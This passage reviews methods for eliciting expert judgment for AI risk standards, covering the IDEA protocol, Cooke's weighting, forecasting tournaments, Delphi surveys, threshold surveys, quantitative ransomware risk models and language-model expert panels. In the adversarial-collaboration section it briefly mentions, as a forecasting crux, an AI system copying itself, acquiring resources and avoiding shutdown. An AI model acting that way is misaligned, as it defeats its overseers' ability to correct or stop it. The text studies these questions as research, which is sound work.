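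A committee choosing a test method could easily face a hidden profile. Suppose everyone knows that method A is slow and expensive. One member also knows that it catches a failure that method B misses, another knows that developers find it hard to game, and a third knows that its results hold up when a different laboratory repeats it. Each of them may think that A has one advantage and two drawbacks, and the committee may choose B without considering the three advantages together. A Delphi study that returned only the median would fail in the same way. An organiser would do better to ask each member privately for relevant facts and circulate the combined list before anyone states a preference.

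The trivia experiments provide little evidence about this problem. Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which no student was likely to have special knowledge, and they expect structured procedures to show a larger advantage where participants can tell each other something new. Members of a standards panel can do that. The prediction is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

### The IDEA protocol

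The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is meant to combine the private estimates of Delphi with the discussion of a nominal group. Ecologists and risk researchers in Australia developed it for problems with little data, and others have since applied it to the use of AI in cyberattacks.

1. **Investigate.** The experts receive the questions and background material, do their own research and send in private estimates with reasons.
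2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names. The group talks about what the questions mean, what evidence each person used and why the answers differ. Nobody has to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually as an average with equal weights.

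To estimate a quantity with IDEA, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest plausible value, then a best guess, and finally their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two limits. The limits come first because people who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it, and because starting with the limits makes them think separately about reasons for low and high values.

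The last part replaces a common instruction to give a range with, say, 80% confidence. Most people are bad at setting a range to match a given percentage, and somewhat better at judging how confident they are in a range they have already given.

Experts state different levels of confidence, so the facilitator has to rescale their ranges before combining them. Suppose an expert estimates how many of 100 attempts at an attack would succeed. The expert gives a lower limit of 10, an upper limit of 40 and a best guess of 20, and is 60% confident that the true number lies within those limits. To get an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which moves the lower limit to about 7 and the upper limit to about 47. This assumes that the width of the range grows in proportion to the stated confidence, which is convenient but has no deeper justification.

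Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-part question in 2010 in three small studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts on disease or marine life. Once rescaled to 80% confidence, the experts' ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared formats directly, the four-part question did moderately better than a version that set the confidence level in advance, though the size of the difference was very uncertain.

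The whole protocol has had fewer controlled tests. Hemming and colleagues published a trial in 2018 in which 76 people, in eight groups, predicted 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages almost always beat the individuals, and the second estimates were better than the first. The discussions also revealed that participants had understood some questions differently, which a median would have hidden. However, every group discussed its estimates, so the trial can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of a second chance to think.

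A related project called repliCATS used IDEA to predict whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. In a validation study, its groups classified 84% of the findings correctly. That is a good score, and the task resembles standards work because participants had to read a technical claim and judge whether to trust it.

### Weighting experts by their record

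Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed instead that organisers test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. Researchers have used his "classical model", set out in a 1991 book, to study subjects including volcanoes, nuclear safety and ice sheets.

The organiser writes a set of seed questions, usually ten or more, on the same subject as the real ones. The organiser knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should land in the four intervals these values create 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

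The calibration score measures how far the expert's results depart from that pattern. Write *p* for the four expected shares and *s* for the shares that the expert actually gets. The gap between them is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

which is zero when the two match. With N seed questions, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is perfectly calibrated. The calibration score C is the probability that such an expert would, by bad luck, get a gap at least this large.

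The score falls steeply with extra misses. An expert who answers 20 seed questions scores 1 if the true value falls outside their 90% range twice, once on each side, and the other 18 true values are split evenly above and below their medians. With six misses, three on each side, the score falls to about 0.10. With ten misses, five on each side, it falls to about 0.00014.

Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the model adds an information score K. It measures how concentrated an expert's answers are, compared with an even spread over a range slightly wider than the one that all the answers cover. The weight is then

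w = C × K if C is at least α, and w = 0 otherwise

where α is a cut-off. The organiser divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. Information scores rarely differ between experts by more than a few times, while calibration scores can differ by thousands, so calibration dominates. In the example, even if the expert with ten misses gave answers three times as informative as those of the expert with six, the latter would get about 250 times the weight. In practice a panel of ten may end up depending on two or three people.

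Critics dispute whether this weighting improves answers to new questions. The organiser usually chooses α to give the combined panel the best possible score on the seed questions, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the panel will do well on new ones. In 2008 Robert Clemen held back seed questions, calculated the weights from the rest and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time was an unfair test, because it shifts weight towards experts who did badly on the omitted question.

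In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 newer studies. Performance weighting did better in all but one study on the seed questions used to set the weights. They then set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. In this test, performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

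That result favours Cooke's model, but it depends on how the answers are scored. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted answers were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, and they scored higher because they were about twice as informative. Someone who plans to act on a best estimate may accept that trade-off, but someone setting a limit on catastrophic risk should be more reluctant, because a range that is too narrow can make a dangerous system look acceptable. Equal weights seem the safer default for setting such limits, with the performance-weighted result reported next to them.

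AI has the advantage of supplying seed questions quickly, because benchmark scores for new models come out every few weeks and an organiser could ask experts to predict them. But an expert who can predict a benchmark score may have no special insight into how criminals will use the model. Cooke's model works only if skill on the seed questions carries over to the real ones, and nobody can check whether it does for AI catastrophes.

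### When experts on AI risk try to persuade each other

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the first large attempt to apply these ideas to AI catastrophe. Of its 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The other 80 were experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or biological risks. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

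The AI experts and superforecasters barely changed their estimates over months of exchanging reasons, although the evidence about feedback suggests that this should have brought the two groups closer. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

All of this took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The short-run questions are more useful because many now have answers. When the institute scored these in 2025, superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Systems from two companies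 reached that level in July 2025.

The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views of the long-run risks. The short-run results therefore don't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. A standards body could not have used the short-run scores, as in Cooke's method, to decide which group to believe about catastrophe.

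The institute followed this with a smaller and more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg and colleagues, describes the exercise. The participants were 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the two groups read each other's arguments, talked and looked for "cruxes", which are questions that will have an answer by 2030 and whose answer would change somebody's estimate of the risk by 2100.

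Neither side moved much towards the other. The worried group finished with a median forecast of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

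The two groups agreed far more when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, which included large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon things could go wrong and how badly, although the question about extinction by 2100 had made it look like a dispute about whether AI is dangerous at all. This finding is more useful for a standard than either median, because people who disagree about extinction this century might still agree on which warning signs a developer should test for.

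### The missing comparison: who writes the questions

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the questions themselves. The students who estimated the number of telephones in Africa, for example, could not challenge the question. The researchers varied how people communicated and how their estimates were combined. They compared talking with writing, sharing reasons with sharing averages, and weighting estimates equally with weighting them unequally.

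The classical Delphi method included an open first round, which some Delphi studies use and which Rowe and Wright think could be valuable. But the experimental studies they reviewed all skipped it, so the tallies in Delphi's favour are for a version with a predetermined agenda. The adversarial collaboration let participants propose and choose cruxes, but it had no comparison group that worked from a fixed list.

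These experiments provide convincing evidence about estimates but almost none about agendas, because measuring accuracy requires a question with a known answer, which the researcher has to choose in advance.

The trial that NIST could run, in which judges count the hazards found under fixed and open agendas, would avoid this because it scores lists instead of estimates. A record of real failures could replace the judges. Suppose an AI product has been in use for two years and its developer has kept a confidential record of every failure. The researcher could give each panel the documents that existed before release, ask which risks to test, and then count how many of the real failures each panel would have tested for.

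## Surveys and Delphi panels on AI risk

There is no failure data for catastrophes that have not happened, so researchers who want experts' views on them mostly run surveys, and the answers cannot yet be checked against outcomes. In the main recent surveys, the organisers wrote the questions, so the results show fairly well what surveys with a fixed agenda can deliver and what they miss.

### Who answered the survey of 272 experts

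The largest is the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. Panelists needed either at least two years in a relevant job (for example, at an AI lab, a government AI agency or a think tank) or at least three substantive research contributions on AI risk or governance. Of the 272 panelists, 269 met the job criterion and 228 met both.

The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put a form online where experts could nominate themselves, and used its professional networks. It could track responses only for the first two methods. Of the 826 people it invited through them, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so respondents presumably came through the form and the networks, but we don't know how many experts saw those invitations and didn't respond.

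The paper acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts are. The survey also let each expert rate only the risks they knew, which may raise the estimates further, because people tend to specialise in dangers they take seriously. To measure the first effect, an organiser could take a random sample of the people who declined to take part and pay them to answer two or three of the questions. Without such a check, we can guess the direction of the bias but not its size.

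The panel also had few members from some of the groups and regions that matter for standards. Among those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, while nine people worked for frontier AI companies and twelve for governments. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and two people were in Africa.

The panel's attrition was low, at 21%, whereas *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) cites a report of attrition above 90% in some Delphi studies. The panel's own paper lists many panel members among its 188 authors, and the prospect of authorship may have helped to keep them.

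### What the panel estimated

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The middle level, "substantial", covers up to 99 casualties or $100 million in losses, and "severe" covers up to a million deaths or $10 billion. An expert who expected substantial harm but thought worse was possible could put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

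If practices do not change, the average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Catastrophe, current practices | Catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
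| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The last two columns may not show how much precautions help, because, as the paper warns, the biggest falls may simply have occurred where there was most room to fall. Experts were also given only a one-sentence description of the precautions, because a detailed package might have anchored them on arbitrary numbers. Two experts may therefore have had quite different policies in mind.

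The averages can hide large differences between experts' answers. For example, the average estimate for the chance of catastrophe from environmental harm was 12% even with precautions, and only 34 experts claimed to know the subject. If four of them had said 90% and the other thirty had said 2%, the average would also have been 12%. The real answers may have been less lopsided, but a median next to each average would have helped readers judge whether a few high answers had raised it.

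Adding up the panel's average probabilities gives a rough test of whether they are plausible. Eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more come to at least 2.1, which implies that, on average, at least two of the 24 risks will have turned catastrophic by late 2030 if practices do not change. This holds however the risks are related, although one disaster may count under several headings. The paper cautions against concluding that a catastrophe is nearly certain, because the risks are probably correlated and much of the total could come from a modest chance that many things go wrong together.

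The paper acknowledges doubts about its panel's calibration. The panelists are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and the paper cites the gap between experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament. In the panel's defence, it notes that the estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is not close enough for a standard, because the true figure could be 2% when the panel estimates 20%, and a limit of 5% or 10% would be met in one case and exceeded in the other.

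A committee might still use the study to rank risks, but the ranking depends on the question asked. The team also asked every expert to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 27% of the panel. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth when ranked by severity. The study suggests that experts may have been swayed by prominent risks outside their own field or cared about harms that the severity scale did not capture well.

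### What the fixed questions left out

The fixed questions most clearly failed on the item about AI welfare. The harm scale had no place for it, and the list of seven kinds of actor left out AI systems, so nobody could rate how vulnerable they are. In the comments, one expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk was nothing, but thought that otherwise it could mean suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Nobody can express that view by distributing 100 points. Others were unsure whether to rate harm to AI systems or the harm people might do by wrongly believing that AI systems have feelings.

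Saeri and colleagues rightly left the item out of their main charts and told readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant. However, their headline claim that all 24 risks stay above 5% seems to include it. The pilot, in which six experts thought aloud while answering, had not led the team to add a column for AI systems.

Giving participants a little control would probably have solved this. The experts could send comments with their ratings, so after the first round the team could have asked them which questions made no sense and rewritten those. Rewriting would have lost the comparison between rounds for only one of the 24 risks.

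Some of the categories were also very broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with an off-the-shelf AI tool. A developer can train its model to refuse the lone attacker but has little influence over the state, so the panel's 21% is a poor guide to how much such a safeguard would achieve. Experts also pointed out that "infrastructure provider" combined companies that supply computing power with companies that supply data, which have different responsibilities.

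The organisers knew that their categories were coarse, but finer ones would have given the experts too much work for three rounds. This is a fair reason to keep the list short, but it doesn't show that the organisers had to choose every item on it. After the first round, the panel could have voted to split two or three of the most serious categories and drop a few that hardly anyone worried about, which would have left the workload about the same.

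### What the panel agreed on

The panel reached consensus on who is vulnerable to AI risks and who should deal with them. For nearly all the risks, the median expert rated AI users and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable. The panel rated suppliers of computing power and data as the least vulnerable. The median expert assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, and a large share to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

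Agreement was much more common at the ends of the scale. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and on 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The paper concludes that experts agree most about who is highly exposed. This is probably true, but the consensus rule may exaggerate it. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the answers must be 5, which nearly meets the rule's requirement for answers at the median. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee any such share of 3s. However, the rule also requires 90% of answers to lie within a point of the median, which is easier to meet when the median is 3, since three of the five grades lie within a point of 3 and only two within a point of 5.

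There is also some doubt about which rule the team applied. The main text requires more than 60% of answers to fall on the median, the supplement requires more than 50%, and the notes to the charts mention only the 90% condition. Anyone who plans to cite an item as agreed should recalculate the level of agreement from the public data.

The paper treats disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, so better evidence could settle it. Disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, such as whether a company that rents out computers should answer for what its customers build. The consensus on responsibility is therefore evidence of what this panel expects from developers. It would carry more weight if more than nine panel members had worked for the companies that would bear most of the duties.

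### Agreement on thresholds that stops short of a number

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, 268 of them from a network of AI specialists that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In September and October 2024, 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All the questions were optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 on the first question to about 113 on the last, so the later results come from participants who were willing to keep answering through a long survey.

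The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also agreed that a company should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), and that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47) and "enforceable" (1.46). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and were mildly against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of stakeholders (1.08).

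Some of this agreement may exist only because experts read the same words differently. "Future-proof" can mean that a threshold survives changes in technology or that somebody updates it often. The paper uses the second meaning but admits that the term may have confused people. An expert who wants a permanent limit and one who wants a yearly revision could both have chosen "strongly agree". "Enforceable" is also ambiguous because it can describe the threshold itself or the laws behind it, so neither statement would pass the EPA's clairvoyance test.

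Agreement was also weaker on questions closer to a decision. The average response was 0.00 on whether a company should be barred from releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold. The experts gave almost equal, moderate support to setting risk thresholds by expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), though these methods could produce very different thresholds. A standards committee could use the survey to draw up a fairly good list of properties that a threshold should have, but it would still have to set the threshold itself.

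Private-sector experts and others were clearly split over thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Experts outside the private sector tended to agree that such thresholds should identify systems for closer scrutiny (average score 0.79), while private-sector experts tended to disagree slightly (−0.17). Private-sector experts were also less supportive of having companies notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). The published averages are all multiples of one twelfth for the private sector and one thirty-third for everyone else, which suggests that these comparisons rest on groups of only 12 and 33 people.

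The team also ran a public consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024, because they expected their statements to have blind spots. Forty-five people answered six open questions, and at least three of them also took the survey. They supplied a good deal that a list of agree-or-disagree statements would have missed:

- Fourteen suggested thresholds based on where a company deploys a system and how many people use it.
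- Eleven wanted thresholds for a system's autonomy, such as an ability to copy itself.
- Five proposed thresholds for economic impact, such as the value added by automating research.
- One raised the number and effect of interactions between AI systems, which tests of a single system may not reveal.

Ten people also recommended scenario planning to find the right thresholds. These counts show what came to mind for 45 volunteers, not how much support the ideas have. The survey could have measured that support, but it overlapped with the consultation, so the consultation's ideas could not shape the survey's statements. Running the consultation first would have added a few weeks and let the 166 experts rate the new proposals.

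The most basic objection came from participants who doubted that thresholds are a suitable tool for governing advanced AI. The survey never asked about this directly, and the paper acknowledges that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Four participants complained that the fixed answers were too restrictive for people who rejected the survey's assumptions. Such people could object in the open comment boxes, but it is unknown how many other participants would have agreed.

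### A Delphi study that looks for disagreement

In a Policy Delphi, a 1970 variant of the Delphi method, the organiser tries to bring out the full range of positions on a policy and the assumptions behind them, so lasting disagreement is a useful result. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used one to study European AI governance in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 experts and ran two rounds between April and June 2024. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 taking part in both. Only three of the 29 participants came from industry.

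The Policy Delphi departed from the usual Delphi method in two ways. New people could join in the second round, to widen the range of views, and participants received only the general findings of the first round instead of the full results. Nobody revised an earlier answer, but the questions changed. The second questionnaire concentrated on specific policies and dropped ranking questions, which participants had said were hard to answer. Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, kept their questions fixed while people changed their answers. The Policy Delphi's approach made it easier to fix a bad question, but its results cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

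In the first round, participants rated the likelihood and desirability of each development separately, on scales from 1 to 5. This is the study's best feature, and standards bodies could copy it to keep forecasts separate from preferences.

| Development | Average probability | Average desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Robust global AI governance exists by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
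| The EU creates citizen panels or similar bodies | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| The EU AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe limits on larger models | 2.68 | 3.33 |

Ojanen and colleagues report a "desirability-probability gap" and conclude that experts saw the most desirable policies as the most improbable. The gap is real, but the conclusion is slightly overstated. Experts rated global governance and citizen panels only slightly below the midpoint for probability, and they rated severe limits on larger models as both less desirable and less probable than either. With about 22 answers per question, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

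The gap should still interest people who write standards. If experts want a safeguard but do not expect anyone to adopt it, a committee can ask what stands in the way. A single rating of "importance" would hide this gap. Written answers can help identify the obstacles, and in this study experts mentioned slow democratic procedures and the race between AI developers. The question format also affected the results. Citizen participation scored 4.14 for desirability when experts rated it on its own, but it came last when they ranked it against four other priorities, although the average ranks of all five were close.

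The study also measured consensus, which it called "high" when at least 80% of answers fell into two neighbouring grades. The forecast about limits on larger models met this rule because 41% of the panel thought them unlikely and another 41% were neutral. The forecast that AI will outpace governments also met it, with 81% calling it likely or very likely. Both would fail the rule of Saeri and colleagues, because fewer than half the experts chose the median answer. A committee therefore cannot assume that "high consensus" means the same level of agreement in two Delphi reports.

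Eighty percent of the second-round panel disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. Yet the same panel gave work on standards through bodies such as ISO and IEC the highest average rating among forums for global cooperation on AI. The two results are compatible if the experts objected to industry control and not to standards, but the first question combined them, so we can't be sure.

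### Agreement that a measure is good does not prove that it works

A 2023 survey asked experts about safety practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. It is now mainly of historical interest. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, describe it as the only earlier study of expert consensus on AI safety practices and criticise it for collecting ratings without reasons. They asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures and explain their ratings. They had found these measures in the literature and refined them at a workshop.

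Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would effectively reduce that risk. For independent audits before release, the range was 62% to 87%. For each of the 27 measures, at least 91% of the experts thought it was technically feasible.

These numbers are high, and a committee could reasonably use them to decide which measures to look at first. But the survey assumed that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators, and those conditions are the most likely to fail in practice, especially for a voluntary standard. The experts were judging how audits would perform under favourable conditions, and the paper's title overstates this by calling the measures "effective". The authors ask for empirical evidence on whether the measures work.

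In a review of research methods, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, Le (2026) argues that a Delphi study can support a claim about what experts agree on but nothing stronger, and that some papers nevertheless report agreement as evidence of effectiveness. Adding rounds does not solve this problem, because it only measures the experts' opinions more carefully. Experts may also share a belief because they have read the same few papers, in which case 76 agreeing answers provide much less evidence than 76 independent ones would.

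In the thresholds survey, experts agreed on a goal before anyone had shown how to reach it. The most popular statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, but Schuett and colleagues note that it remains unclear what information outsiders would need to do this.

For some measures, a standards body could get direct evidence fairly cheaply. To test audits, it could ask a developer to plant known flaws in copies of a model, give each copy to a different auditor without identifying the flaws, and count how many the auditors find. If they found three out of twenty, the audits would need more work even if every expert surveyed had endorsed them.

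## Numbers for risk models, from experts and from language models

Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to judge a risk's whole route to catastrophe at once. A quantitative risk model breaks such a route into parts, such as how many people will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed, and experts estimate each part separately. This shows much more precisely where they disagree. But whoever chooses the parts decides which routes to harm the experts consider.

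Companies already need such models, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model the most serious risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods and that there is no consensus on what they are.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

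Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out one detailed proposal. The team works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. It treats the risk from a type of attack as a product of four numbers:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team's main worked example is a ransomware attack on a small company. The attackers get in through a flaw in a program exposed to the internet, steal and encrypt the company's data, and demand money. The baseline, which assumes no useful help from AI, has 10 attackers who each make 200 attempts a year, or 2,000 in total. It also assumes that 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000. If 5% of attempts succeed (a figure chosen here for illustration), there are 100 successful attacks and 30 payments a year, for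 a total of $16.5 million in ransom, plus recovery costs.

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each step, because an attacker has to get through several steps. The team takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. Small changes at each step compound, so if AI raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 70% to 80%, the overall chance rises from 17% to 33%.

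To estimate the effect of AI, experts look at a task from a benchmark and assume that it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate each number in the risk model for attackers who have full use of that system, and repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. This produces a table linking benchmark performance to damage. When a new system comes out, a developer can look up its score in the table without consulting the experts again, at least until AI systems can solve the hardest task in it.

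### A ransomware model and its nine experts

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The team chose the nine from hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and method, with help from four cybersecurity experts, and favoured attacks that had been common in the past. The team then drew up the steps and baseline numbers for each attack, and one outside expert reviewed each risk model. The team usually accepted reviewers' corrections to the numbers.

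A reviewer who sees a finished model may just accept it. To test this, the team gave one reviewer twelve probabilities with reasons, after deliberately falsifying three of the probabilities and the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about whether reviewers catch wrong numbers, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that a reviewer would notice a step missing from the model. The team acknowledges the risk of anchoring and suggests an alternative that takes more work, in which several experts each build a risk model and then try to agree on one.

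For the ransomware case, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in a panel that followed the IDEA protocol. The risk model had ten numbers to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of the two rounds. The experts could revise any number after the online discussion, but the procedure had no stage for adding or removing a step in the risk model. A panel like this can take up to a month of part-time work, and the team ran one for just the ransomware model out of its nine risk models.

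The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% and a quantity has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI system became more capable. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability. In the simulated totals for yearly damage, a minority of very high values pulled the average above the range that held the middle half of the results.

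*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot that showed such disagreement. Experts estimated a single step, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating and deploying malware. The baseline without AI was 25%. Seven people finished the two-hour workshop, but the team excluded two who had misread the question, so the answers on the harder tasks come from only five people, in two separate discussion groups.

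For the second-hardest task, their first answers were spread fairly evenly, at 32%, 35%, 40%, 55% and 60%. After the discussion, one group answered 55%, 60% and 60%, and both members of the other answered 33%. The average of these five final answers is 48%, which nobody gave as an answer. The first group had concluded that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malware work is messier than hacking puzzles, so solving the puzzles is weak evidence that an AI could help with it.

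Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but the case should worry an organiser who runs only one discussion group. Either group alone would have produced a narrow range and appeared to agree. An organiser can easily check whether an answer depends on who is in the group by running two groups or mixing the members between rounds.

The experts also kept asking for clarification about how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task once or every time. They had no formal power to rewrite the scenario, but the later methodology settled the last point by specifying that the AI solves the task more than nine times out of ten.

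### How the rule for combining answers can decide the result

Suppose a standard requires developers to hold back a system if the probability of a certain harm exceeds 15%. Three experts estimate this probability at 1%, 10% and 50%. Developers would have to hold the system back if the standard used the mean of these estimates, about 20%, but not if it used the median, 10%.

A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The organiser converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The cube root of their product is about 0.104, which converts back to a probability of 0.104/1.104, or about 9%. So with the same expert answers, the developer has to hold the system back if the organiser uses the arithmetic mean, but may release it under either of the other rules.

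The rules also react differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Experts' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 18% |
| 1%, 20%, 50% | 24% | 20% | 12% |

If the least worried expert lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.01%, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than three quarters. An expert who wanted the system released could exploit this by giving a tiny estimate. The mean gives an alarmed expert more influence. If the other two experts say 1% and 10%, any estimate above 34% from the third pushes the mean over the limit. The median is resistant to both kinds of influence, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried expert is.

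If the organiser thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability to act on. The geometric mean of odds responds better to new evidence. If a test result doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds double too, which is not true of the mean. For a limit on catastrophic harm, the mean seems the better default, since a one-in-three chance that the expert who said 50% is right is a good reason to delay a release. The standard should name the rule before anyone collects the answers, so that nobody can choose the rule to get the result they want.

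In a model with several steps, the organiser also has to decide when to combine the experts' answers. Suppose an attack has two steps. One expert gives the first step a 90% chance of success and the second 10%, and another expert gives 10% and 90%. Each believes the attack has a 9% chance of success. If the organiser averages the answers at each step and then multiplies the averages, the result is 50% × 50%, or 25%, far higher than either expert believes. Murray and colleagues avoid this by having a computer pick one expert at random, draw all the numbers from that expert's ranges, work out the damage, and repeat this many times. Each expert has equal weight, so the average result is a mean as described in the table, with the same sensitivity to high answers.

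### Panels of language models

The SaferAI team had nine risk models with dozens of numbers each, and estimating them all would have taken far more expert time than it could get. The team therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and used the resulting estimates for the eight risk models that had no human panel. One human expert checked all the values for implausible ones.

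Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware case. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these gaps multiply, the human panel's estimate of how much AI raises the total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

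In the risk models for two of the nine attacks, damage fell when attackers used the AI systems of 2025. The team offers two explanations. The first is that, according to the simulated experts, clumsy AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way. The second is that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average as an artefact of the method. For quantities, the method calculates the average as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the ends of the fitted range. A baseline with a best guess of 10 and a range of 5 to 100 has an average of about 24. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 11 but gives a range of 8 to 15, the average drops to about 11. This artefact is a good reason to follow the team's advice against using its exact figures for decisions.

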